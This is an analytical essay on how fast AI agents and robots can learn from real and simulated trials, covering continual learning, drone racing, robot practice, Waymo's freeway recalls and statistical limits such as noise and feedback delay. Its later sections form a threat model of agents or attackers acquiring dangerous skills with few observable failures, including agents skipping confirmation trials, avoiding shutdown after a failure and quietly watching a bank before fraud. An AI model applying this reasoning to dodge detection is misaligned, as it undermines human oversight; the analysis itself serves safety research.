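Continual learning means continuing to learn after deployment and keeping what was learned. Its best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so an update that improves one skill can damage another by changing weights it depends on, and the new training data contains no sign of the damage.

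Thinking Machines trained a model on a company's documents to make it the company's internal assistant. The training raised the model's score on questions about the documents from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 45%.

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes material from earlier training with the new. When general conversations made up 30% of the training data, the model scored 79% on instructions but 36% on the documents. No mixture restored the original instruction score of 85%. A second round of training, with an earlier version of the model as the teacher, brought the instruction score back to 83% and raised the document score to 41%. The company would have to repeat both stages whenever the assistant needed to learn something new.

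Another approach separates slow weights, which hold general abilities and rarely change, from fast weights, which store new lessons. The fast weights are often a small adapter attached to a frozen model. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but while attached, the adapter can still interfere with the model's general abilities. In the same experiment, a model with an adapter learned less from the documents and still became worse at following instructions.

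Test-time training updates the weights while the model works on a particular problem. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such methods reset the weights afterwards. The reset prevents lasting damage, but it also discards what the model learned.

The evidence on distilling context into weights is mixed. After Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on programming with SDPO, its average score on four unrelated measures fell only from 43.5 to 42.4, slightly better than the 41.8 it scored after GRPO. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to learning from expert demonstrations. But a later study, *Denser ≠ Better*, found that SDPO speeds up specialisation without preventing forgetting, and can collapse on unfamiliar material.

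The small loss in the programming test is encouraging, but it followed training on only one kind of task. An agent that updated its weights every night would run the same risk each time, and losing one point a night would soon ruin its performance.

### What deployed agents keep

In late 2026, agents that carry lessons from one session to the next generally store them as text. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe memory-based agents as keeping their weights frozen and retrieving reflections, procedures or records of past attempts. Developers still apply reinforcement learning and self-distillation mainly before deployment, although a few recent systems update their weights during use. In a 2026 industry conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker similarly presented training on saved records of a deployed model's work as possible now, and continuous improvement from repeated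 updates as something for the future.

Text may also be the better place to store most lessons. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model worked through the tasks in each setting one after another, attempting each task at least 16 times. The researchers scored only the attempts it made at a task before learning anything from that task, so a higher score meant that lessons from earlier tasks had helped.

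| How the model kept its experience | Average success |
|---|---|
| It kept nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates from SDPO | 27.1% |
| Weight updates from GRPO | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in context and weight updates from GRPO | 51.6% |

SDPO alone made the model slightly worse on average and much worse with the apps, where its success rate fell from 58% to 45%. This fits the more pessimistic findings about SDPO. GRPO added only about two points to the best result from memory alone.

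The most successful memory kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding new ones when it was full. Replacing the oldest attempts with newer ones scored slightly lower, at 47.9%. A small set of early successes therefore provided most of the benefit, at least over streams of 21 to 44 tasks. Over a year of work, an agent would have to summarise its experience, search it or discard some of it.

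Memory also saved the model time looking up things it had already learned, but with the database, the model increasingly submitted answers without running a query to test them. Adding GRPO largely restored the checking. An agent that relies on its notes in this way may keep making a mistake after the system it works on has changed.

The need for many trials already offers little protection against lasting learning of skills that can be written down in words or code. If an agent can find a method within one session, it can save the method in a file and reuse it later without any breakthrough in continual learning. Its developer may never have tested the agent with that file.

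Some skills are hard to put into words. Thinking Machines contrasts a scientific result, which is easy to explain once found, with a sport, which people learn only through repeated practice. The coding agent that learned from its environment's source code ran into the same limit with the simulated robotic hand.

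## Can simulation replace practice in the physical world?

Skills that are hard to put into words still take practice, but a robot can do much of it in a simulator, where a crash breaks nothing and thousands of copies can train at once. No simulator matches the world exactly, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap, so a skill that works in simulation may fail on the real robot. Only the real-world trials needed to close this gap count towards N.

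A few real flights can now be enough real-world practice for racing drones. Driverless cars have practised far more, on roads and in simulation, but their developers still discover some of the cars' mistakes in live traffic.

### Making reality look like one more simulation

If a drone's motors produce 12% less thrust than its data sheet lists, a controller that has practised only with the listed thrust may let the drone sink into the bottom of a gate. Developers can guard against this with domain randomisation, which means training the controller in many versions of the simulator, each with slightly different motors, weights and air resistance. If some versions have similarly weak motors, the controller will have practised with thrust close to the real drone's. Developers can also vary how the simulated world looks, for example by changing the lighting and the colour of the walls.

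In symbols, training looks for the controller π that maximises:

**J(π) = E_ξ[R(π, ξ)]**

Here ξ is one version of the simulator, R(π, ξ) is the reward the controller earns in it, and E_ξ is the average over all versions. Because only the average counts, the controller gives up some performance in each version to do better in the others. A driver who can't tell whether the road is icy makes a similar compromise by slowing down before every bend.

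A controller with a memory can do better, because it can work out which version it is in. In 2019 OpenAI trained such a controller, entirely in simulation, to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. The simulator widened its range of conditions whenever the controller did well. The controller practiced for about 13,000 simulated years, roughly as long as AlphaStar's self-play. An ordinary algorithm chose the moves, so the controller only had to learn to turn the cube without dropping it. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a simulated attempt, it slowed down and then recovered, apparently by working out the physics again.

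The controller learned without any real trials, but it was unreliable. The real hand succeeded in 60% of attempts that needed 15 turns, but in only 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

A racing drone is easier to simulate than a hand because it should touch nothing in flight. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) prepared their drone, Swift, in four steps.

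1. They trained a controller in a simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while cameras in the hall recorded exactly where the drone was.
3. They compared these records with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimate of its position, and built statistical models of the errors.
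4. They added the errors to the simulator and trained the controller for another 20 million steps.

Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. The pilots had practised on the track for a week.

The 50 seconds covers only the last adjustment. Kaufmann and colleagues also used flights on the track to fit their model of the air's effect on the drone, and they recorded 483 laps by Swift during the week, slightly more than by any of the pilots. But they didn't need all those laps to train Swift. When they repeated the adjustment with new flight data, it hardly improved.

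Swift was also fragile. It couldn't recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make it fail.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that won under stricter conditions at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera on each, banned outside tracking equipment and didn't let the teams measure the track precisely. The team couldn't correct its simulator as Kaufmann's team had, so it relied on domain randomisation and varied many of the drone's physical properties by 40% or 50%. MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament and set the fastest time, 16.56 seconds. Crashes probably decided much of the tournament, since the official results give no finishing time for any of the three pilots in their races against MonoRace, or for MonoRace in the final.

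Lap times in the simulator closely matched those on the track, but crash rates did not. In simulation, every version of the controller finished about 90% of its runs. On the real track, the most reliable version finished 38 of 43 flights, while the faster one that won the time trial finished five of seven. It crashed both times because hard turns pushed the drone's motion sensor beyond its limit. On other flights, the camera cable bent under the force of the turn and touched nearby electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The simulator was built from the equations of flight and did not model the cable. Real flights were valuable here mainly because they exposed faults that nobody had thought to simulate.

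Visual appearance has been harder to transfer from simulation than motion. MonoRace avoids much of the problem by using one network to find the gates in the image and another to fly. *SkyDreamer* (2025) compares four earlier systems that flew directly from images. Only one had transferred from simulated images to a real camera. The other three flew real drones but used images generated by computer from the drone's tracked position.

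Other teams have come close to these results. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with tracking equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

For this one skill, simulation has nearly removed the safety buffer. A team with a good model of its drone can do almost all the training in private, and an observer watching for clumsy early flights might see only a few minutes of tests. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such fast flight has obvious military uses, though a race track with known gates is far simpler than a battlefield.

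### Learning on the robot itself

Small errors in a simulator matter more when a robot has to grip, push or insert things. Some researchers therefore train directly on the robot and have cut practice time to hours or even minutes.

DayDreamer, a 2022 project, ran the Dreamer method on real robots without a simulator or demonstrations. HIL-SERL, from 2024, let a person take over whenever a robot arm was about to make a mistake, and the arm learned from these corrections as well as from its own attempts. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used a similar mix of corrections and practice to train π*0.6, a large pretrained model that controls robots from images and spoken or written instructions. After practice, one robot made espresso for 13 hours. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these systems, combined real practice with simulated practice in a video model.

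| System | Real practice | Result | What it took for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayDreamer | About an hour | A four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk | A detailed reward that the researchers wrote by hand |
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks | Near-perfect success at tasks such as fitting parts to a circuit board | Demonstrations, human corrections, resets and a pretrained vision network |
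| π*0.6 | Repeated rounds of practice on each task | Over twice the output on some of the hardest tasks, with about half the failures | Demonstrations, human corrections, success labels and a large pretrained model |
| WorldSample (Xue and colleagues) | 24 minutes to 2 hours per task | 82% average success on five tasks | 20 demonstrations, human corrections and a pretrained video model |

WorldSample tries to learn more from each real attempt. It takes the actions the robot performed, changes them slightly, and has the video model predict what would have happened. A separate model judges whether each imagined attempt succeeded. Unlike Dong and colleagues, Xue and colleagues train on these imagined attempts, but they limit their influence in case the model is wrong:

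**ρ = ρ_max / (1 + κHᵖ)**

ρ is the weight of imagined data in training, and ρ_max is its upper limit. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how random the robot's choice of actions is. The settings κ and p control how quickly the weight falls as H rises. With κ = 1 and p = 2, for example, an H of 3 would cut the weight to a tenth of its limit. The robot therefore learns mostly from real attempts at first and uses more imagined ones as H falls.

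With WorldSample, the arm learned to insert an object with 95% success after 30 minutes. On the hardest task, assembly, it reached only 42% after two hours. WorldSample averaged 82% over the five tasks, compared with 64% and 69% for two methods that rely more heavily on generated video.

The video model had trained on a lot of general footage, but its predictions for this arm were poor. Adding the human demonstrations helped only a little. Its predictions became accurate after it trained on the robot's own attempts, probably because these included mistakes and recoveries that a skilled demonstrator never shows. Pretraining reduced the amount of real practice the robot needed but didn't eliminate the need for it.

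Published training times also depend heavily on the set-up. When Xue and colleagues ran a version of HIL-SERL on their own arm and tasks, it averaged 56% success after 83 minutes, far below the original project's near-perfect results. The tasks and hardware differed, so this doesn't show that the original figures were wrong. But reports of robots learning in an hour aren't a reliable guide to how fast a new robot will learn a new job.

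Minutes of practice also teach a robot only one narrow task. At WorldSample's average of 64 minutes, a single arm would need about 44 days of continuous work to learn 1,000 such tasks one after another, and 44 arms would need about a day. People would also have to provide 20,000 demonstrations, at 20 per task, and stand by to correct the robots. At present, this need for human help probably slows robot learning more than the number of trials does. It also means that somebody is usually in the room while the robot learns.

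### Waymo's real and simulated miles

According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, and its software had driven billions more in simulation. That is probably at least ten simulated miles for every real one.

Waymo's latest simulator is a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Companies have usually trained driving simulators only on data from their own cars. Genie 3 had already been trained on a wide variety of video, so Waymo's version can also generate things the fleet has never encountered. Engineers can request a tornado, an elephant or a lorry facing the wrong way. The model produces both camera images and the distance measurements that the car's laser sensors would return.

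It can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, to show what would have happened if the car hadn't given way, and turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there. A single near miss, even someone else's, could provide a lot of practice. However, Waymo's announcement gives examples but no measurements, so it doesn't show that a convincing-looking simulated elephant moves like a real one, or that practising with it improves the car's driving.

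The software drives very well on city streets. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of about 1,020). It also reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it uses public crash reports and publishes its methods. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, though it had a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's more recent figures show 84% fewer injury-causing crashes in Austin.

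Neither comparison can separate what the cars learned in simulation from what they learned on the road. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where the most serious trouble of 2026 began.

### Cones in the wrong place

On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo reported these incidents to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It stopped freeway rides again, updated the software in June and resumed service on 25 June.

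The update didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. ABC News, in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), reports that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and that the next day a car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide the same day. Nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents. At the end of November, more than seven months after the first case in Phoenix, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy.

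One explanation is that the simulator didn't contain the right closures. Waymo's filing doesn't mention simulation, so outsiders can't tell whether it did. Even if engineers simulated thousands of closures, they may have placed the cones too neatly or made the other traffic too predictable.

A better simulator would help with that, but according to the filing, another cause in some cases was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Software could practise with perfectly realistic cones and still learn to cross them at the wrong times.

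A flood earlier in the year showed this more clearly. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove into it. Two months earlier, Waymo had demonstrated its new simulator with a scene of a flooded, quiet cul-de-sac, though it may not have used such scenes in training. Still, being able to simulate a flood doesn't determine what a car should do in one. Waymo's first response was to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding.

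These situations are all more ordinary than a tornado. Most drivers have met a closed lane, and engineers would certainly think of simulating one. But they can easily miss a particular arrangement of cones, signs and surrounding traffic that confuses the software. Suppose one such arrangement turns up once in 10 million miles. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 800 years. A fleet that has driven 271 million miles would have met it about 27 times. The simulator may never show it unless somebody asks for it or it appears by chance.

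Real driving therefore remains necessary for finding mistakes that the developers didn't anticipate, even when the cars learn mostly in simulation. Fixing a mistake can also take several attempts. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a similar history with stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing them, but most of the known violations happened after the update.

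The freeway case is also a rare example of the safety buffer working much as its supporters hope. The trials were physical and public, video of the 6 November incident spread widely, and a regulator stepped in five days later. But Waymo operates recognisable cars, must report its crashes and needs permission to drive. It also needs to be far more reliable than an attacker might need to be.

### What is easy and hard to simulate

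Software is the easiest setting to simulate, because a copy of a program behaves almost exactly like the original. Kaufmann and colleagues make this point about games, where a learner can practise in an exact replica of the test. Zhang's coding agent had the same advantage when it read and ran the source code of its environments. A private company network is harder to copy accurately, because an outsider may not know which programs it runs, how the company has set them up or who is monitoring it.

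Physicists have long known the main equations for the motion of rigid objects, and engineers can measure most of the numbers they need. Three short flights were enough to correct Swift's errors. The faults that remain tend to come from sensors, wear and loose parts.

Contact is harder to simulate, and soft materials are probably harder still. Whether a peg slides into a hole or jams can depend on a fraction of a millimetre, and a shirt can crumple in many ways. Robots now learn some of these tasks with minutes or hours of real practice, but WorldSample reached only 42% success at assembly after two hours.

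Living systems are much harder to simulate than machines. A cell runs thousands of linked chemical reactions, and nobody has measured the rates of many of them. Two patients can respond differently to the same dose. A model that predicts part of such a system can rule out bad candidates and reduce the number of experiments needed, but somebody still has to test the rest on real cells, animals or people.

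Whole human institutions are the hardest setting to simulate. People notice what others are doing to them and change their behaviour, and an organisation's reaction may depend on one employee or a warning circulated last week. A single conversation with an institution may be easier to simulate than a living cell, since a language model can play a suspicious bank clerk well enough for an agent to rehearse a phone call. But the model can't reliably predict what the bank will do over the next six months.

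Many tasks span several of these settings. A car's movement is relatively easy to simulate, and Waymo's cars rarely have trouble steering. The failures behind its November recalls involved lanes that people had closed and police officers' hand signals. In one case, a car hit something after the officer directing it briefly dropped out of view.

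## Which limits on learning would bind even a perfect learner?

A better learning algorithm might have taught Waymo's cars to handle closed lanes after fewer mistakes, but it couldn't have given them data on an arrangement of cones that nobody had ever recorded. To separate these two problems, imagine a perfect learner that draws every valid conclusion from its evidence and always runs the most informative trial next. Anything that would still slow this learner is a limit set by the world.

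Learners have a lot of room to improve, but better software wouldn't make a coin toss predictable or a lung disease progress faster. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better software could eventually make the same hardware about ten trillion times as useful for AI. They don't treat the brain as the ceiling, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution searched blindly for the brain's design. They call their estimate rough, and it measures computation, not real trials.

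### Noise

Suppose an agent completes a task 300 times without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of a clean record over n trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives statisticians their "rule of three":

**no failures in n trials → failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence**

If an agent gets through 300 attempts without a failure, we can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. A perfect learner couldn't conclude much more from the same record, because an agent that fails once in 200 attempts on average still has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without a failure.

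*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At the 2013 rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars were twice as safe, this measurement would take twice as many miles.

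Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to the first figure, but they would be enough only if nobody had died during those miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes the car stays the same, but Waymo keeps updating its software. Injury rates are much easier to measure because injuries are more common. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

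Noise also makes it hard to tell which of two methods is better. Suppose one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 55%. The usual formula for the number of trials each method needs is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 limits the chance of missing a real one to 20%. The formula gives about 1,560 trials of each method. Telling 50% from 90% takes about 17 trials of each, while telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,000. A learner can therefore make its first large improvements quickly even when results are noisy, but the small improvements that turn a good performer into a very reliable one take many more trials.

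Some apparent noise comes from poor measurement. A team that recorded only MonoRace's crashes might have attributed them to chance, but the drone's own data pointed to an overloaded motion sensor and a bent cable. A perfect learner would collect such data wherever it could and so need fewer trials. The formula applies to the variation that remains after the learner has measured everything it can.

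### Feedback delay

Feedback delay is the time between an action and the evidence of whether it worked. A learning round is one cycle of acting, seeing the results and changing the plan. If a learner needs R rounds and the delay is D, then:

**T ≥ R × D**

Ten rounds with a 30-day delay take at least 300 days, whether there is one copy or a million, because no copy can plan a round until the results of the previous one are in. The formula T = N / (K × r) leaves out this delay, so when it gives a shorter time than R × D, the number of rounds times the delay, R × D is the correct time.

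Drug trials show that learning can be slow because the world responds slowly, even when the learner is fast. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given rentosertib to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that normally comes before a company applies for approval. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to identify the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In its July description of the trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its programmes take 12 to 18 months on average to find a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods, and that each makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules. The company's figures suggest that AI has more than halved the time needed to find a candidate.

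The Phase 3 trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Even if they all started on the same day, the company would have to wait a year for the results, and adding patients wouldn't shorten the wait. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a trial of admilparant, another drug for the same disease. That trial had about 1,255 patients and also measured their lung capacity at week 52. The extra patients reduced noise but didn't remove it. The lower dose worked significantly better than a placebo, but the result for a dose twice as high wasn't statistically significant.

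A better learner could shorten some delays by recognising early signs of the outcome. In rentosertib's previous trial, which had 71 patients, those who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. If the change at 12 weeks reliably predicted the change at 52, a learner could fit four rounds into a year. But somebody has to follow patients for a year to find out whether it does, unless records of earlier trials already provide enough evidence. A 12-week trial would also miss any side effect that first appears in the tenth month.

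### What parallel copies can do

Copies of an agent can pool their experience by writing lessons in a shared file, as colleagues do. They can also send full records of their attempts to a central program, which calculates one weight update from all the records and gives every copy the new weights. Each copy then starts the next round with whatever the update captured from all the attempts, including skills that are hard to put into words.

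Pooling trials across copies works very well against noise. Comparing the 50% method with the 55% method takes about 3,120 trials. If each trial lasts an hour, one agent needs 130 days, while 3,120 copies need an hour. Pooling would also shorten RAND's 400 years. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises the question of why anyone would use only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, or in about five months if driven around the clock.

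This works only if the copies' trials are independent. A thousand copies that trade in the same market on the same day will mostly win or lose together. If the correlation between any two results is ρ, then n trials contain only as much information about the average result as this many independent ones:

**independent trials = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

If the copies' results have a correlation of 0.01, a thousand copies provide as much information as 91 independent trials, and a million provide as much as just under 100. After that, the learner gains more from another day in the market than from another copy.

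Copies also need to compare results often enough. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied several learners searching together for the best of a set of options. If k learners communicate only once, they can in general learn at most about √k times as fast as one, so 10,000 copies would be at most about 100 times as fast. To learn k times as fast, they need more rounds of communication, though the number of rounds grows slowly with the accuracy required. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, later worked out almost exactly how much faster each extra round can make the learners.

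The minimum number of rounds a learner needs matters most when each round comes with a long delay. Mathematicians study this with the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, each of which gives a random reward around its own average. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. In the batched version, the learner must commit to a whole batch of choices before seeing any of the results.

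Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, analysed the case of two options with clinical trials in mind. Their learner tries both equally often in the first batch and then runs a statistical test. If one option is clearly better, the learner uses it from then on. If not, it tries both again in the next batch. With n trials split into B well-chosen batches, the regret in the worst case grows roughly as:

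**n^(1 / (2 − 2^(1 − B)))**

The table gives the result for a million trials. It ignores constants and slowly growing factors, so only the relative sizes mean anything.

| Learning rounds | Regret over a million trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 (one trial at a time) | 1,000 |

Four rounds are therefore nearly as good as a million. With a 30-day delay, a million trials one after another would take about 82,000 years, while four rounds would take 120 days.

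*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options. After each round, its learner drops the options that are clearly worse. The rounds start short and grow quickly, so the learner doesn't waste many trials on bad options early on. With four rounds and a million trials, the first round ends after about 1,600 trials, the second after 63,000 and the third after 400,000. The paper also proved that no learner can do much better with the same number of rounds, even if it decides the size of each round as it goes. But squaring the number of trials, from a million to a trillion, adds only about one to the number of rounds the learner needs.

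In the worst case, the options are hard to tell apart. When one is clearly better, a learner that sees each result immediately loses very little, and a batched learner needs more rounds to match it. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) gives a method whose number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of trials. For a million trials, that is about 14 rounds, again ignoring constants.

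These results weaken the case for relying on feedback delay in activities where a developer can run many trials at once. However, they assume that the learner has the full list of options from the start, that each option's average outcome never changes, and that the trials are independent. Testing drug doses comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but many other activities don't.

Opponents, for example, change their behaviour. Esfandiari and colleagues also analysed a setting in which rewards can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next. In that setting, a batched learner needs at least about √(n/k) rounds to do as well as a learner that sees each result immediately, where n is the number of trials and k is the number of options. For a million trials and ten options, that is about 316 rounds, or 26 years with a 30-day delay. This is a worst case, because a real bank's fraud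 department can't change its defences that freely. But a learner will probably need many more rounds against people who adapt than against a disease that doesn't.

In other activities, the learner can't list its options until it has seen earlier results. For example, a safe might have ten doors, one behind another, each with a ten-position dial, and it might take a month to find out whether a setting was right. Ten copies with ten identical safes can try every position on the first door at once, learn the right one after a month, and move on to the second, so they need ten rounds, or ten months. If a copy can set all ten dials in advance, ten billion copies could try every combination in a single month. Parallel trials can therefore replace rounds even here, but each extra door that the copies try in the same month multiplies the number of copies they need by ten. A good theory of how the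 safe works would save rounds with far fewer copies.

### Events that happen only once

Some situations happen only once, so a learner can't practice them through repetition. The next election will have different candidates, and a bank that has met a new kind of fraud will have learned from it by the next attempt. Running a million copies of the learner doesn't help, because there is still only one event. After one trial without a failure, the exact version of the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%.

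People can succeed at things they have never done before. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after NASA's crews had rehearsed most of the mission in simulators and on earlier flights. An agent can do the same with any plan it can split into familiar parts, but all the parts have to work in the same attempt. If a plan has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time, and less if the steps interfere with one another in ways nobody rehearsed.

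How well a learner does at such events depends on how much it can infer from other evidence. Yudkowsky's (2008) short story *That Alien Message* puts the limit extremely high. In the story, people somewhat cleverer than us notice stars flickering in a pattern that encodes a picture, sent at one bit a second. Another picture arrives every ten years. After four pictures, they have worked out enough of the physics of the senders' world to predict the fifth almost exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

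The mathematics is the same as in the earlier example of a machine with 1,024 possible rules, where each bit of evidence can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability. The ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives simpler ones more weight. A program L bits long starts with a probability of about 2^−L, so about L useful bits could be enough to single it out. Suppose a law of physics takes 1,000 bits to write down. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains over 7 million bits before compression, so the amount of raw data doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's claim.

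Computation is a much bigger problem. There are about 10³⁰¹ different programs of 1,000 bits, and no computer could ever test them all. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Solomonoff induction needs infinite computing power, and he offers to bet, though not at extreme odds, that nobody will come close to using sensory information with full efficiency. A real reasoner has to guess which hypotheses are worth testing. Physicists have often guessed well, so a machine might still learn far more from its evidence than people do, even if it can't reach the ideal.

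Missing information is harder to get round, because computation can't replace it. The computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the apple example in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. Once the first few frames show that the apple accelerates steadily, further frames add almost nothing. They don't show why it accelerates, and the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. Two falling apples even count slightly against Newton's theory, since they don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each one by about a nanometre in ten seconds (titotal gives a tenth of this, apparently through an arithmetic slip). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 1790s with a 160-kilogram ball and a very sensitive balance, enclosed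 to keep out the wind.

titotal adds that the apple and the grass in the example pictures were both computer graphics, made with software that doesn't include general relativity. A reasoner that deduced the theory from them would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

Yudkowsky and titotal agree on more than it seems. Yudkowsky accepts that evidence carries no information about things it is unconnected with, and titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more to work with than two pictures. Their disagreement matters because the safety buffer depends heavily on whether the answer an agent needs has left traces in data it can get. The laws of physics have left many traces, and textbooks already explain most of these laws. But there may be no data yet that shows whether a particular bank clerk will ring back next Friday to check a transfer. The agent might be able to find out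 by watching the bank for a few weeks, which takes time but doesn't require attempting fraud.

### Having a skill and proving it

Most of these limits make it harder to verify a skill than to acquire it. Suppose an agent does a job with a 1% failure rate. To show that its rate is no higher than that, it would have to complete 299 attempts in a row without failing, which it would do only 5% of the time. Even an agent with a 0.1% failure rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A developer who needs this proof must either build an agent much more reliable than the standard requires or run many more trials.

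An agent that doesn't need proof can act much sooner. In the comparison between a 50% method and a 55% method, it could try each 100 times and choose whichever did better. It would pick the right one about three times in four, using a fifteenth of the trials a proper test would take. Perchet and colleagues build the same behaviour into their learner. If the statistical tests are still inconclusive when the last batch begins, it will "go for broke" and use the option with the better average. This is sensible because the learner will have no later chance to use anything more it finds out.

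Noise therefore slows careful developers much more than reckless agents, which can skip any trial meant only for confirmation. Feedback delay is harder to avoid, since even a reckless agent has to wait for the results it learns from. An agent may also want to be very sure before it acts if it expects people to shut it down after one failure.

Someone who runs many agents against many targets has less reason to wait. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, about 150 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. This is the rule of three again, applied to successes instead of failures.

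## Which dangerous activities require real-world practice?

An attacker who can tolerate 149 failures for one success still needs somewhere to make those attempts, and whether such a place exists depends on the activity. The main factors are whether the skill is already in existing data, whether an agent can practise in simulation, how long it waits for feedback, and whether anybody notices when it fails. These factors vary widely between cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud, armed force and AI research. AI research does no direct harm, but a better learning algorithm would reduce the practice that the other four require.

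### Attackers can practise on a copy

An attacker can practise on a private copy of most software, and an attempt often takes only seconds. Descriptions of past flaws are public, and language models have been trained on many of them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The review distinguishes finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

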